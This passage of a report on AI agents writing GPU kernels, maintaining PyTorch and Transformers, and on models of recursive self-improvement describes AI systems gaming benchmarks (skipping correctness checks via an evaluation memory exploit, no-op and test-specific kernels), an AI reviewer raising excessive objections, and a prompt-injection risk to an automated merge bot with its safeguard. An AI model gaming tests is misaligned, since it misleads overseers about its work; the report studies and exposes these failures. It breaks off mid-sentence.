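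Better tools for the agents can matter as much as a better model. Nvidia's CAKE gives agents a special language that makes a kernel's schedule explicit and lets software check it before the kernel runs. In a test on Nvidia's B200 chip, the best kernel written this way ran at 1.144 times the speed of a tuned library, compared with 0.928 times for the best kernel that agents wrote directly in Nvidia's usual programming languages. When agents repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, the developers' system added a rule to catch it.

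### A speed test for training code

Agents can use the same loop on a whole training program. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

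The 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. Engineers have usually already removed the obvious waste from code for a large training run, so there is much less left to find. The human figure is how far a researcher would get in a working day or less, not the best a person could ever do, so dividing 52 by 4 doesn't show how many times better the model is.

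Comparing the models with each other is more useful, because they all start from the same code. On this task, the gain grew 17-fold in less than a year. However, people chose the task and wrote the checks. Training a small model probably also avoids many problems of a large run, such as coordinating thousands of chips and recovering when some fail.

### Kernels that only look fast

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI said its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make operations 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch. (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips.) Outside analysts could not confirm the gains, and within days the company issued a correction. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it skip the correctness check.

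The company had used KernelBench, a popular set of 250 tasks from Stanford in which a model rewrites PyTorch code as faster kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists other ways models have passed its tests. Some wrote a kernel but never called it, using PyTorch's version instead. Others submitted a kernel that did nothing, which passed because the test read memory that still held the correct answer.

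A kernel can also be correct only for the numbers used in the test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe a ReLU kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote. The standard test uses only numbers from 0 to 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The kernel returned any input that had the test's shape without computing anything, and the test recorded a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues also ran every kernel on inputs multiplied by −1, which exposes this trick, and on inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01.

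They also made the comparison with PyTorch fairer. Nvidia's recent chips can multiply tables of numbers much faster if they first round the numbers to about three significant digits, which is usually accurate enough for AI models. Users can turn this on in PyTorch with one line of code, but the standard KernelBench test leaves it off. A model's kernel could therefore use the fast mode, stay within the permitted error, and seem much faster than PyTorch.

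Under the standard test, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. With both corrections, the average fell to 0.88, and none of the other six models tested did better. The two corrections affected different tasks:

| GPT-5.5's average speed relative to PyTorch | Single operations | Chains of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| After one correction | 1.17 (extra inputs) | 0.88 (faster PyTorch) |
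| After both | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Agents may still be able to beat PyTorch despite these averages. Each model wrote five kernels per task without seeing any measurements, and the fastest correct one counted. KernelAgent, which had many rounds of feedback, beat torch.compile on 65 of the 100 single operations. GPT-5.5 also beat PyTorch on about half the tasks, and a company can use those kernels and ignore the rest. But 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch, which could stop a model from fitting on the chip. The standard test doesn't measure memory use.

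Even when measured honestly, a kernel's speedup depends on the baseline. One of KernelEvolve's kernels performs a convolution, which slides a small pattern of numbers along a sequence. PyTorch's direct version is slow, so engineers often rearrange the data and use the version for images, which chip makers have tuned more carefully. The table shows the new kernel's speed relative to both versions.

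| Chip | Relative to the direct version | Relative to the image version |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

The gain over the better baseline is modest on Nvidia and AMD chips, whose libraries are mature, and large on Meta's own chip. Another Meta kernel ran 9.8 times as fast as a PyTorch program that handled nine kinds of data one at a time. In a full production test, the kernel doubled the speed.

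The convolution results are for the input size that Meta's ads model uses. On a much larger input, the new kernel took twice as long as the image version. Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to tune a kernel for one shape, and Meta's software switches back to the standard kernel when the new one would be slower. A public library has to handle whatever inputs its users supply, so its developers need tests on many shapes. PyTorch tried 12 of KernelAgent's kernels on a total of 144 shapes and found similar gains. Nvidia's agents produced kernels for two data-analysis methods that were 1.42 to 2.12 times as fast across more than 400 shapes, with software that picks a kernel for each shape.

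Small numerical errors are harder to judge. If the test allows an error of 0.001 and the correct results are all around 0.0005, a kernel that returns only zeros would pass. An error that is harmless in one operation may also grow as later layers of the model use the result. Tightening the limit isn't a complete solution, because it would reject kernels that merely round differently.

### Better tests

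One remedy is to test the kernel inside a working model. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into the software that serves a language model, then measures how quickly the model responds and whether its answers are still accurate. A kernel that reuses old results soon makes the model's answers wrong. The programs that measure speed and accuracy run separately, so the kernel can't alter them.

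Another is to compare kernels with the chip's theoretical limit instead of with PyTorch. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models, using calculations like the one for the ReLU example. A score of 0.5 means a kernel matches the baseline, and 1 means it reaches the limit. Kernels from Nvidia's own agent had a median score of 0.732, which left room for improvement. While the agent worked, the team flagged 14.5 percent of its submissions for gaming the test and used what they learned to block such tricks.

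Building these tests takes skilled work because, like other verifiers, they catch only the failures that somebody anticipated. JetBrains, which used AlphaEvolve to speed up code completion, says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

### Agents with and without human direction

A contest at the 2026 MLSys conference, on machine learning and computer systems, invited teams to enter kernels for serving language models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Teams could have an AI agent run the whole search for a kernel or let a person guide the agent. The organisers judged the kernels on correctness and speed.

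Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* how their University of Washington team entered both the autonomous and guided modes of the contest, which had 245 submissions. In the track for a type of attention designed to handle long texts with less computation, their autonomous entry took first place and their guided entry took second. Another of their autonomous entries came third in a different track. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 wrote all the team's kernel code, and no one on the team edited it.

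In the guided mode, a person usually gave the agent one sentence at a time. The person might tell it to use the chip's matrix multiplication units, or point out that the slowest case had short inputs. The agent then studied the profiler's measurements, changed the code and tested it again. In the autonomous mode, the agent also decided what to work on next.

The result suggests that human direction is no longer necessary for a competitive kernel, but it can't show that direction makes kernels worse. Kamahori and colleagues write that the guided entry placed behind the autonomous one, but they list the awards as separate categories, so the ranks may not reflect a direct comparison. Both entries came from one team, and a single pair of results could easily depend on luck. People had also made many of the choices beforehand. The organisers set the tasks and the scoring, and the team had worked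 out a procedure of writing a simple correct version, translating it into CUDA and then using the profiler.

The same group's VibeServe system writes an entire new program to serve a particular model, tailored to the chip and pattern of use. In six case studies, its programs matched vLLM and a rival program on a common setup that their developers had already tuned heavily, and were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual setups. As with Meta's convolution kernel, the large gains came where human engineers had done less tuning.

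## Automating the maintenance and review of frameworks

Most changes to a framework are harder to check than a new kernel, and maintainers regularly reject code that works.

### Why working code isn't enough

Suppose an agent finds that a PyTorch function crashes on an empty table and changes it to return zero. Every test passes, but the empty table may come from a mistake elsewhere, which the fix hides. A related function may still report an error in the same situation, so users would have to remember how each one behaves. The fix also breaks any existing program that detects the crash and handles it.

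Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes such cases from Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data. He still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or fixes a symptom but not its cause.

PyTorch maintainer Edward Yang gives another example in his blog post *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025). Language models tend to write overly defensive code, which keeps checking a variable's type even where the rest of the system guarantees it. An agent could easily delete the checks, but if the person directing it doesn't know about the guarantee, the next change will have the same problem. Yang therefore thinks a team should use review mainly to make sure its members agree on how the system works.

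Someone also has to maintain the code after a project accepts it. In the forum discussion *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a contributor to the Mojo programming language says that outside contributors are responsible for a feature only until the project accepts it. In his example, the maintainers later had to edit a very simple file several times.

### PyTorch's rules for AI-written code

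By May 2026, AI was writing many of PyTorch's pull requests. After a meeting of the compiler team that month, Yang wrote *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding* (2026). It describes what some of the team already did and asks the others to do the same. It treats human review, rather than writing code, as the limit on the project's work, and sets different rules for different uses of AI.

| Use of AI | What people have to do |
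|---|---|
| An agent writes what a person would otherwise have written | Read every line and take responsibility for it |
| Many agents fix many bugs at once | Agree first that the fixes are worth the reviewers' time; the person running the agents reviews the results first |
| An agent writes code that nobody reads | Take responsibility for the code, review its overall design, and keep it out of the main repository |

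Authors are supposed to make review easy, for example by separating cosmetic edits from changes in behaviour. Reviewers should ask an agent their routine questions first. If a reviewer does write to the author with a question, the author should answer it personally.

PyTorch's developers experiment with unreviewed code in separate repositories, where mistakes do less harm. They would consider letting some into the main repository if people had reviewed a verifier that checks the code's output.

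The playbook also proposes giving an area's "codeowner", the person who knows that code best, time to object before others change it. If the codeowner doesn't respond within a set period, normal review is enough. The proposal does little for modules such as sparse matrices, which had no active maintainer in June.

Anthropic's Claude Code team, by contrast, looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). The person who merges a change is still responsible for it, but the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). The team can probably rewrite a part that nobody understands more easily than PyTorch's maintainers can, because Claude Code is an application, while PyTorch is a library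 that other people's programs call directly.

### Getting approved changes through the tests

Merging a change takes more than a maintainer's approval of the code. PyTorch's tests run the submitted code on the project's own machines, so a maintainer has to allow them to start when the author is an outsider. In *Workflows never approved for a week*, the contributor Partha-Shankar asks for help with a pull request whose tests had been waiting a week for permission to run. Once the tests have run, someone has to check whether any failures are real.

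Yang's program *mergedog* takes over this work. It handles one approved pull request at a time, as follows:

1. It checks that the latest version is one that a maintainer approved or that mergedog itself wrote.
2. It starts the tests and waits for the results.
3. If a test fails, Claude reads the error and either writes a fix or concludes that the change isn't to blame.
4. If the tests pass, mergedog brings the change up to date with the main code if necessary and runs a larger set of tests.
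5. When those pass too, it posts a summary of what Claude did, and a person gives the command to merge.

One pull request had seven failures. Claude attributed three to a network timeout, one to a test that ran for more than half an hour, and three to a test already known to be flaky. None involved the files the author had edited, so Claude did not change the code. Yang read its explanation, agreed, and merged the pull request despite the failures.

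Another pull request failed because an example in the documentation crashed under a new version of Python and the code broke a formatting rule. Claude corrected two files in about four minutes. Asking the original author to do this would have taken days.

If Claude wrongly judges a failure harmless, a real bug could get into PyTorch, and the person who gives the final command may see only Claude's summary. The program has stricter safeguards against outsiders. It shows Claude only the code and comments that existed when the maintainer approved the request, and it stops if an untrusted person adds anything later. Otherwise, an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add instructions for Claude.

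Agents can also do the earlier work of investigating a bug. Driss (2026), a PyTorch developer, built a tool that gives each agent its own working copy of PyTorch in about 30 seconds, compared with 10 to 30 minutes for a full build. One agent found why a fast version of attention sometimes returned invalid numbers. The code used a reliable method only when a certain dimension of the model was a multiple of eight, and the agent removed this restriction. By March 2026, PyTorch had accepted two fixes made with the tool, and Driss had used it to close four old reports of bugs that no longer occurred. The tool does not submit a fix until a person has written a note explaining why the fix is correct.

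### Approval without a human reviewer

The playbook also announced a system for approving low-risk changes automatically. By November 2026 PyTorch had one called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). An AI reviewer can approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers. The playbook had proposed limiting this to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files.

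GreenLight is an open-source version of RADAR, which Meta uses on its private code. Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Within a year, code changes had doubled in length and each developer was submitting 51 percent more of them, which roughly tripled the amount of code per developer. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of the changes within 24 hours.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain how RADAR decides. Most changes have to pass three kinds of check, and a failure at any of them sends the change to a person:

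- Fixed rules exclude some changes, such as those that require an additional review.
- A risk model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Normally only the safest 5 percent of changes by people qualify. For automated jobs with a good record, the limit is the safest 50 percent.
- A language model reads the code. It has to place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

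RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62 percent). RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

Those ratios are weak evidence of how well the AI reviews code, because RADAR picks changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10 percent of changes that the risk model ranks as riskiest include 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Each of these changes is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one of the others (60/10 divided by 40/90), whoever reviews it. Meta did not assign similar changes at random to RADAR or to people, which it would have to do to measure how well RADAR reviews code. RADAR also excludes open-source code, so its record doesn't cover projects like PyTorch.

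AI reviewers can also raise too many objections. In October 2026, Yang found Claude overly aggressive as a reviewer and wrote it a guide to when a problem should hold up a change. PyTorch's *AI Agents* log includes the guide. One of its rules is that problems already in the code should be fixed separately from the change.

### Thirty-nine versions of one change

In March 2026, Hugging Face's Transformers library was getting more pull requests a day than its maintainers could review. Most came from AI agents, and one maintainer wrote to colleagues, "I think we need to do something drastic."

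Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (April 2026) examines 772 pull requests from roughly the previous ten months. A language model sorted them by title and description, classifying 42 percent as new features, 39 percent as bug fixes and 13 percent as documentation. The number of AI-written requests rose from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026.

One issue asked for a mechanical change to the way models record their intermediate results, and 39 people each submitted a nearly identical pull request for it. Each request changed a different model's file, but a maintainer would have had to go through the same reasoning 39 times. A single combined request could have replaced them all. True duplicates are also common. After someone reports a visible bug, ten or twenty requests to fix it often arrive within hours.

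Hugging Face found that many of the senders were students and junior developers who wanted to help but couldn't tell whether their agent's work was correct. It considered blocking new accounts but didn't want to exclude beginners. Instead it wrote clearer rules for contributors, which it says helped considerably, and tried software that groups requests.

Some of this software groups requests that refer to the same issue or contain similar code. One program uses MinHash, which corpus builders use to find near-copies of web pages. The programs found real duplicates but grouped borderline cases differently. An agent that could use two of them made better groups than either did alone, but it used a very large number of tokens, and someone still had to review what was left.

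### Merging the changes in bulk

The team then made a separate copy of Transformers and had agents try to merge every open pull request into it. An agent took a group of related requests, combined them, ran checks and decided whether to keep the result. In one batch it merged six bug fixes in a row and tested the library after each. It rejected other requests because someone had already made the change. For example, three people had proposed a feature that Transformers already had.

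The team checked whether hundreds of merged changes had broken anything by running three small models (135 million, 360 million and 600 million parameters) on both the original library and the altered copy. They gave each model three tests, covering school science, school mathematics and choosing the most likely ending to a passage. All nine scores were identical between the two versions.

This result shows very little about hidden faults. Every score was a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that each test had as few as 20 questions. In that case, the models gave only 29 correct answers in total, and a fault that spoiled one correct answer in 100 would have left all nine scores unchanged 75 percent of the time. Two of the scores were already zero on the original library, so they couldn't have fallen.

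The tests also ran only a small part of the library. The three models belong to two families, SmolLM2 and Qwen3, so the tests would miss a mistake in the file for any other family. Hugging Face acknowledges the merged changes may have affected code the tests never ran, and wants to run the library's own automatic tests on both versions.

### Whether AI adds to maintainers' work or reduces it

Agents reduce the time it takes to write a change more than the time it takes to review one. Suppose a fix takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent cuts the writing time to ten minutes, a person can submit 24 fixes in the same four hours, and those fixes take 24 hours to review.

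DataFusion, for example, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in less than three hours. Lamb used to feel that anyone who made the effort to write a change deserved a careful review. He couldn't keep reviewing every request that carefully when most new ones probably came from short prompts, and the project changed its review process.

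Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label marked them as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 up to July 2026, including 454 in the Transformers project, the most of any. The monthly total rose from 62 in January to 342 in May, then stayed near that level. Maintainers merged few of these requests and typically closed them within three days. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42 percent of the total, so the count depends heavily on which maintainers mark requests this way.

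Other maintainers expect AI to take over much of the extra work. Yang argues in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* that if an outsider's idea is good and the change needs only mechanical corrections, the maintainer should have an agent finish it instead of waiting for the author. Maintainers can close requests they don't like with a brief explanation, and give each newcomer one chance at their attention.

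*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that tldraw and Flue refuse all outside pull requests and have their maintainers' own agents write the changes. Vercel's AI SDK, which had almost 800 open pull requests in late June, uses teams of agents to sort requests, reproduce bugs and write fixes before a person decides whether to merge. Since September, GitHub has let its Copilot agent approve changes, but only where an administrator turns this on (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

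The submissions may also be getting better. About 80 percent of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, now involve AI. Its maintainer, de Icaza, says in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year.

Better tests and documentation would help both agents and reviewers. In *PyTorch: a reference language* (2026), Yang suggests that developers keep a simple version of a program in PyTorch and use it to check a faster version written by agents, as kernel writers already do. At PyTorch, much of the design knowledge was in internal posts that outsiders and their agents couldn't read. The proposal *RFC: DevLogs* reports that in one case, adding such a post to the public code cut an AI assistant's time to answer a question from 9 minutes to 38 seconds and made a mediocre answer correct.

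Sometimes developers have to change code before agents can maintain it. Agents struggled to repair TorchDynamo, the part of PyTorch's compiler that reads Python instructions, because its developers had added support for Python's features piecemeal. By May 2026, PyTorch's developers were reorganising it to follow Python's internal structure, which had already raised the share of Python's own tests it passed from 38 to 45 percent.

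These methods save maintainers time, mostly on sorting, testing and simple corrections. They help less with deciding what a framework should do, because maintainers can't use a reference program to judge whether a new feature is worth supporting for years. Refusing outside changes reduces maintainers' work more reliably, but it removes one way people become maintainers. Yang concedes that he is "pulling up the ladder", though he thinks beginners can now learn a lot from agents.

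### How AI-written changes have fared

Acceptance rates for changes written by AI agents vary widely between agents. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (February 2026), projects accepted 83 percent of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 67 percent by Cursor, 66 percent by Claude and 45 percent by GitHub's Copilot, averaged across task types. Documentation changes had relatively high acceptance rates.

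Comparisons with people are less favourable to agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (October 2026) cites research in which popular projects accepted agents' changes less often than human ones. Another study it cites found the same for Claude Code when comparing changes by the same authors in the same projects. Reviewers often abandoned the rejected pull requests, and others were duplicates or failed tests. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies of the same dataset have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

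Acceptance also depends on how much reviewers trust AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its tests. They were less willing when AI had written the change, for all eight types of change. For reorganising existing code, 146 reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For adding tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 rated it higher. The survey can't show whether this extra caution is justified.

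Reverts and later bug reports would be a better guide to quality, but there seem to be no published figures for AI-written changes to PyTorch or Transformers. They would be hard to produce because contributors don't always say they used AI. In Raskin and colleagues' sample of changes marked as slop, contributors disclosed AI use in only 14 percent.

PyTorch sometimes reverts an outsider's change because it broke private code at Meta, so a revert doesn't always mean that the author could have caught the problem by testing. The author may also get only a fragment of the error message. The PyTorch playbook proposes having an agent write a small public test that reproduces each such failure, so that later authors can find the problem before they submit.

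## Whether automating this work would make AI progress feed on itself

Agents now tune kernels, select training data and write some of the tasks that other models learn from. People who say that AI is improving itself may mean any of three things:

1. AI speeds up a task, such as writing a kernel.
2. The result of that task makes the next model better or cheaper to build.
3. Each better model raises the rate of improvement again, so progress keeps accelerating even without more chips or researchers.

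Only the last of these is recursive self-improvement in the strong sense. Suppose a laboratory's software (its algorithms, data and code) takes 12 months to become twice as good, and AI help cuts this to 8 months. If every later doubling also takes 8 months, progress is permanently faster but isn't accelerating. In the strong version, the next doublings might take 6 months, then 4.5, and so on.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and distinguish it from an ordinary feedback loop, which arguably most technologies have. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software, but the industry has still needed more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

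### Amdahl's law

A formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. Suppose a development cycle takes time *T*, and a share *f* of it goes to work that becomes *s* times as fast. The other work still takes (1 − *f*)*T*, and the faster work now takes *fT*/*s*. The speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

*S* = *T* / ((1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s*) = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

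If data and software work takes 40 days of a 100-day cycle, making it ten times faster cuts it to 4 days. The whole cycle then takes 64 days, so it is 1.56 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the other 60 days would remain, so the cycle could be at most 1.67 times as fast.

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent because the operation it sped up took about 5 percent of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5 percent.

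| Share of the cycle that speeds up | Speedup if 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few percent of the work. Whether AI does its share 10 or 100 times faster hardly matters when that share is 40 percent, but it matters a great deal when the share is 99 percent.

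The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If engineers prepare the next corpus while the current model is still training, finishing it a month early saves no time unless someone was waiting for it.

### How much computing goes into data

The 40 percent in the example is hypothetical. Anthropic has sorted its model development work into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but it publishes only overall shares, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

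AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates that a leading company used 20 percent of its computing to generate synthetic data in 2024 and will use between 22 and 27 percent in 2027. The forecast labels this part "a best guess".

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) calculated the emissions from the electricity used to develop the Olmo 3 model family. Generating synthetic data caused 675 of the 4,079 tonnes, or about 17 percent. It took 37 percent of the chip-hours, but on a different, less powerful kind of chip. Both percentages leave out the experiments that tested the data. In midtraining and data mixing, 97.5 percent of the computing went to experiments and other development work, and 2.5 percent to the final runs.

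Commercial companies also spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs for the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest includes synthetic data, experiments and unreleased models, but the companies' figures don't separate them.

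If a laboratory uses 20 percent of its computing to generate data, reducing that share to zero would let it do at most 1.25 times as much of everything else. Generating data with less computing would therefore have a fairly small direct effect.

### More work and better data

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people usually do more of something when it takes less time. The laboratory in the example could keep its 100-day cycle and do ten times as much data and software work in the same 40 days. At a workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand RL environments, far more than he could have built himself.

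Ten times as much work won't make a model ten times better. For example, AutoData's agents wrote 1,200 selection rules, and the best ones did about as well as random choice.

A stronger objection is that better data can shorten the rest of the cycle. If a model learns as much from half as many tokens, its training takes half as long. Suppose training takes up 30 of the 60 days of other work, and better data cuts that to 15. The cycle then takes 4 + 30 + 15 = 49 days. This is about 2 times as fast as before, above the supposed limit of 1.67.

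An experiment published by Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that such gains have been large. The researchers took a public training recipe and a public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations. Switching from the oldest corpus to the newest cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. Switching both cut it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 that multiplying the two figures would suggest.

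The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers think that data quality may matter less for large ones, which can absorb more mediocre text. They also point out that the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. Most of the corpora were selected from the same Common Crawl archive, and reselecting the same pages can only help so much. But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that much of this progress came from trying different data and testing the resulting models, which automated researchers could do.

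### What happens to the work that AI can't do

Amdahl's law also takes *f*, the share that AI can speed up, as fixed. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on the July 2025 workshop, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University organised. They found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

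- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the work, and its boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20 percent to 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times. Progress becomes so fast that the tasks AI can't yet do soon become automatable too.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more of the work here too, but improvements become too hard to find and progress levels off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI writes code and runs experiments, but people still have to do things like devise new research programmes, and this limits the overall pace.
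- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. It may be very fast, but people remain central.

Data work has so far looked most like an expanding pie, because as models mastered simple labelling, laboratories began paying specialists to write rubrics and build environments. Framework maintenance looks more like Amdahl's law, because agents can write changes much faster than maintainers can review them, so review limits the overall speedup. Neither comparison helps much in predicting what would happen if AI could also do the specialists' and maintainers' work. That would depend on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

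### A model of growth

Economists describe this race with a simple equation. Let *A* be the quality of the software, measured by how much useful AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of *A* is

*E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort. The exponent β is the rate of depletion, or how quickly the easy improvements run out. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time *A* doubles.

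Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then varies as *A*^(λ − β). Researchers usually express the balance as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. With β set to 1, the growth rate varies as

*A*^(*r* − 1)

Suppose *r* is 1.2. When *A* doubles, research effort also doubles, which alone would multiply the growth rate by 2^1.2, or 2.30. Depletion halves that multiplier, so the growth rate is 1.15 times its old value and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, doubling the effort gives a multiplier of only 1.62, which depletion halves to 0.81, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

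The table shows what this means over ten doublings if the first takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good.

| *r* | Growth rate after one doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.81 times the original | 0.125 times | 15 years |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.15 times | 4 times | 2.9 years |
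| 1.9 | 1.87 times | 512 times | 1.1 years |

If *r* stayed above 1 forever, *A* would become infinite in finite time, which is impossible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Estimates of the returns to research

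Researchers estimate *r* from past progress. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli measures software quality by how efficiently AI models run, which has grown by about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale (a factor of 2.5), and research effort by the staff of leading laboratories, which has grown by about 0.86 (a factor of 2.4). These rates give an *r* of 1.07.

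Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
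| Tadepalli, 2026 | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1.

How far the true value is above 1 also matters. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, after 8.5 doublings. With Tadepalli's 1.07 and β set to 1, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by only 1.05. A tenfold acceleration would then take more than 47 doublings, so the software would first have to become about 200 trillion times as good. In practice, this would look like steady growth, even though a value of 1.07 counts as an explosion in the model.

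The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that laboratories' computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on having more chips. If so, the estimates would be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, so their results depend on where they drew each field's boundaries.

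Tadepalli objects to a more basic assumption in the usual model, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion therefore requires AI both to become able to do more kinds of research task and to do them with less computing. If only the range of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more work, and if only efficiency grows, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law.

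When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and the model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments. If efficiency is the tighter limit, faster kernels and cheaper serving matter more than their modest effect on training time suggests, because they let a laboratory run more automated researchers.

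Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress isn't yet feeding on itself in the strong sense. By their rough calculation, that would require a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, but think it has been rising.

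### If computing power is limited

Automated AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that whether automation would make AI progress feed on itself depends on whether labour can replace experimental computing.

As a simple example, suppose that research effort depends on the number of researchers *L* and the amount of experimental computing *K* in this way, with both starting at 1:

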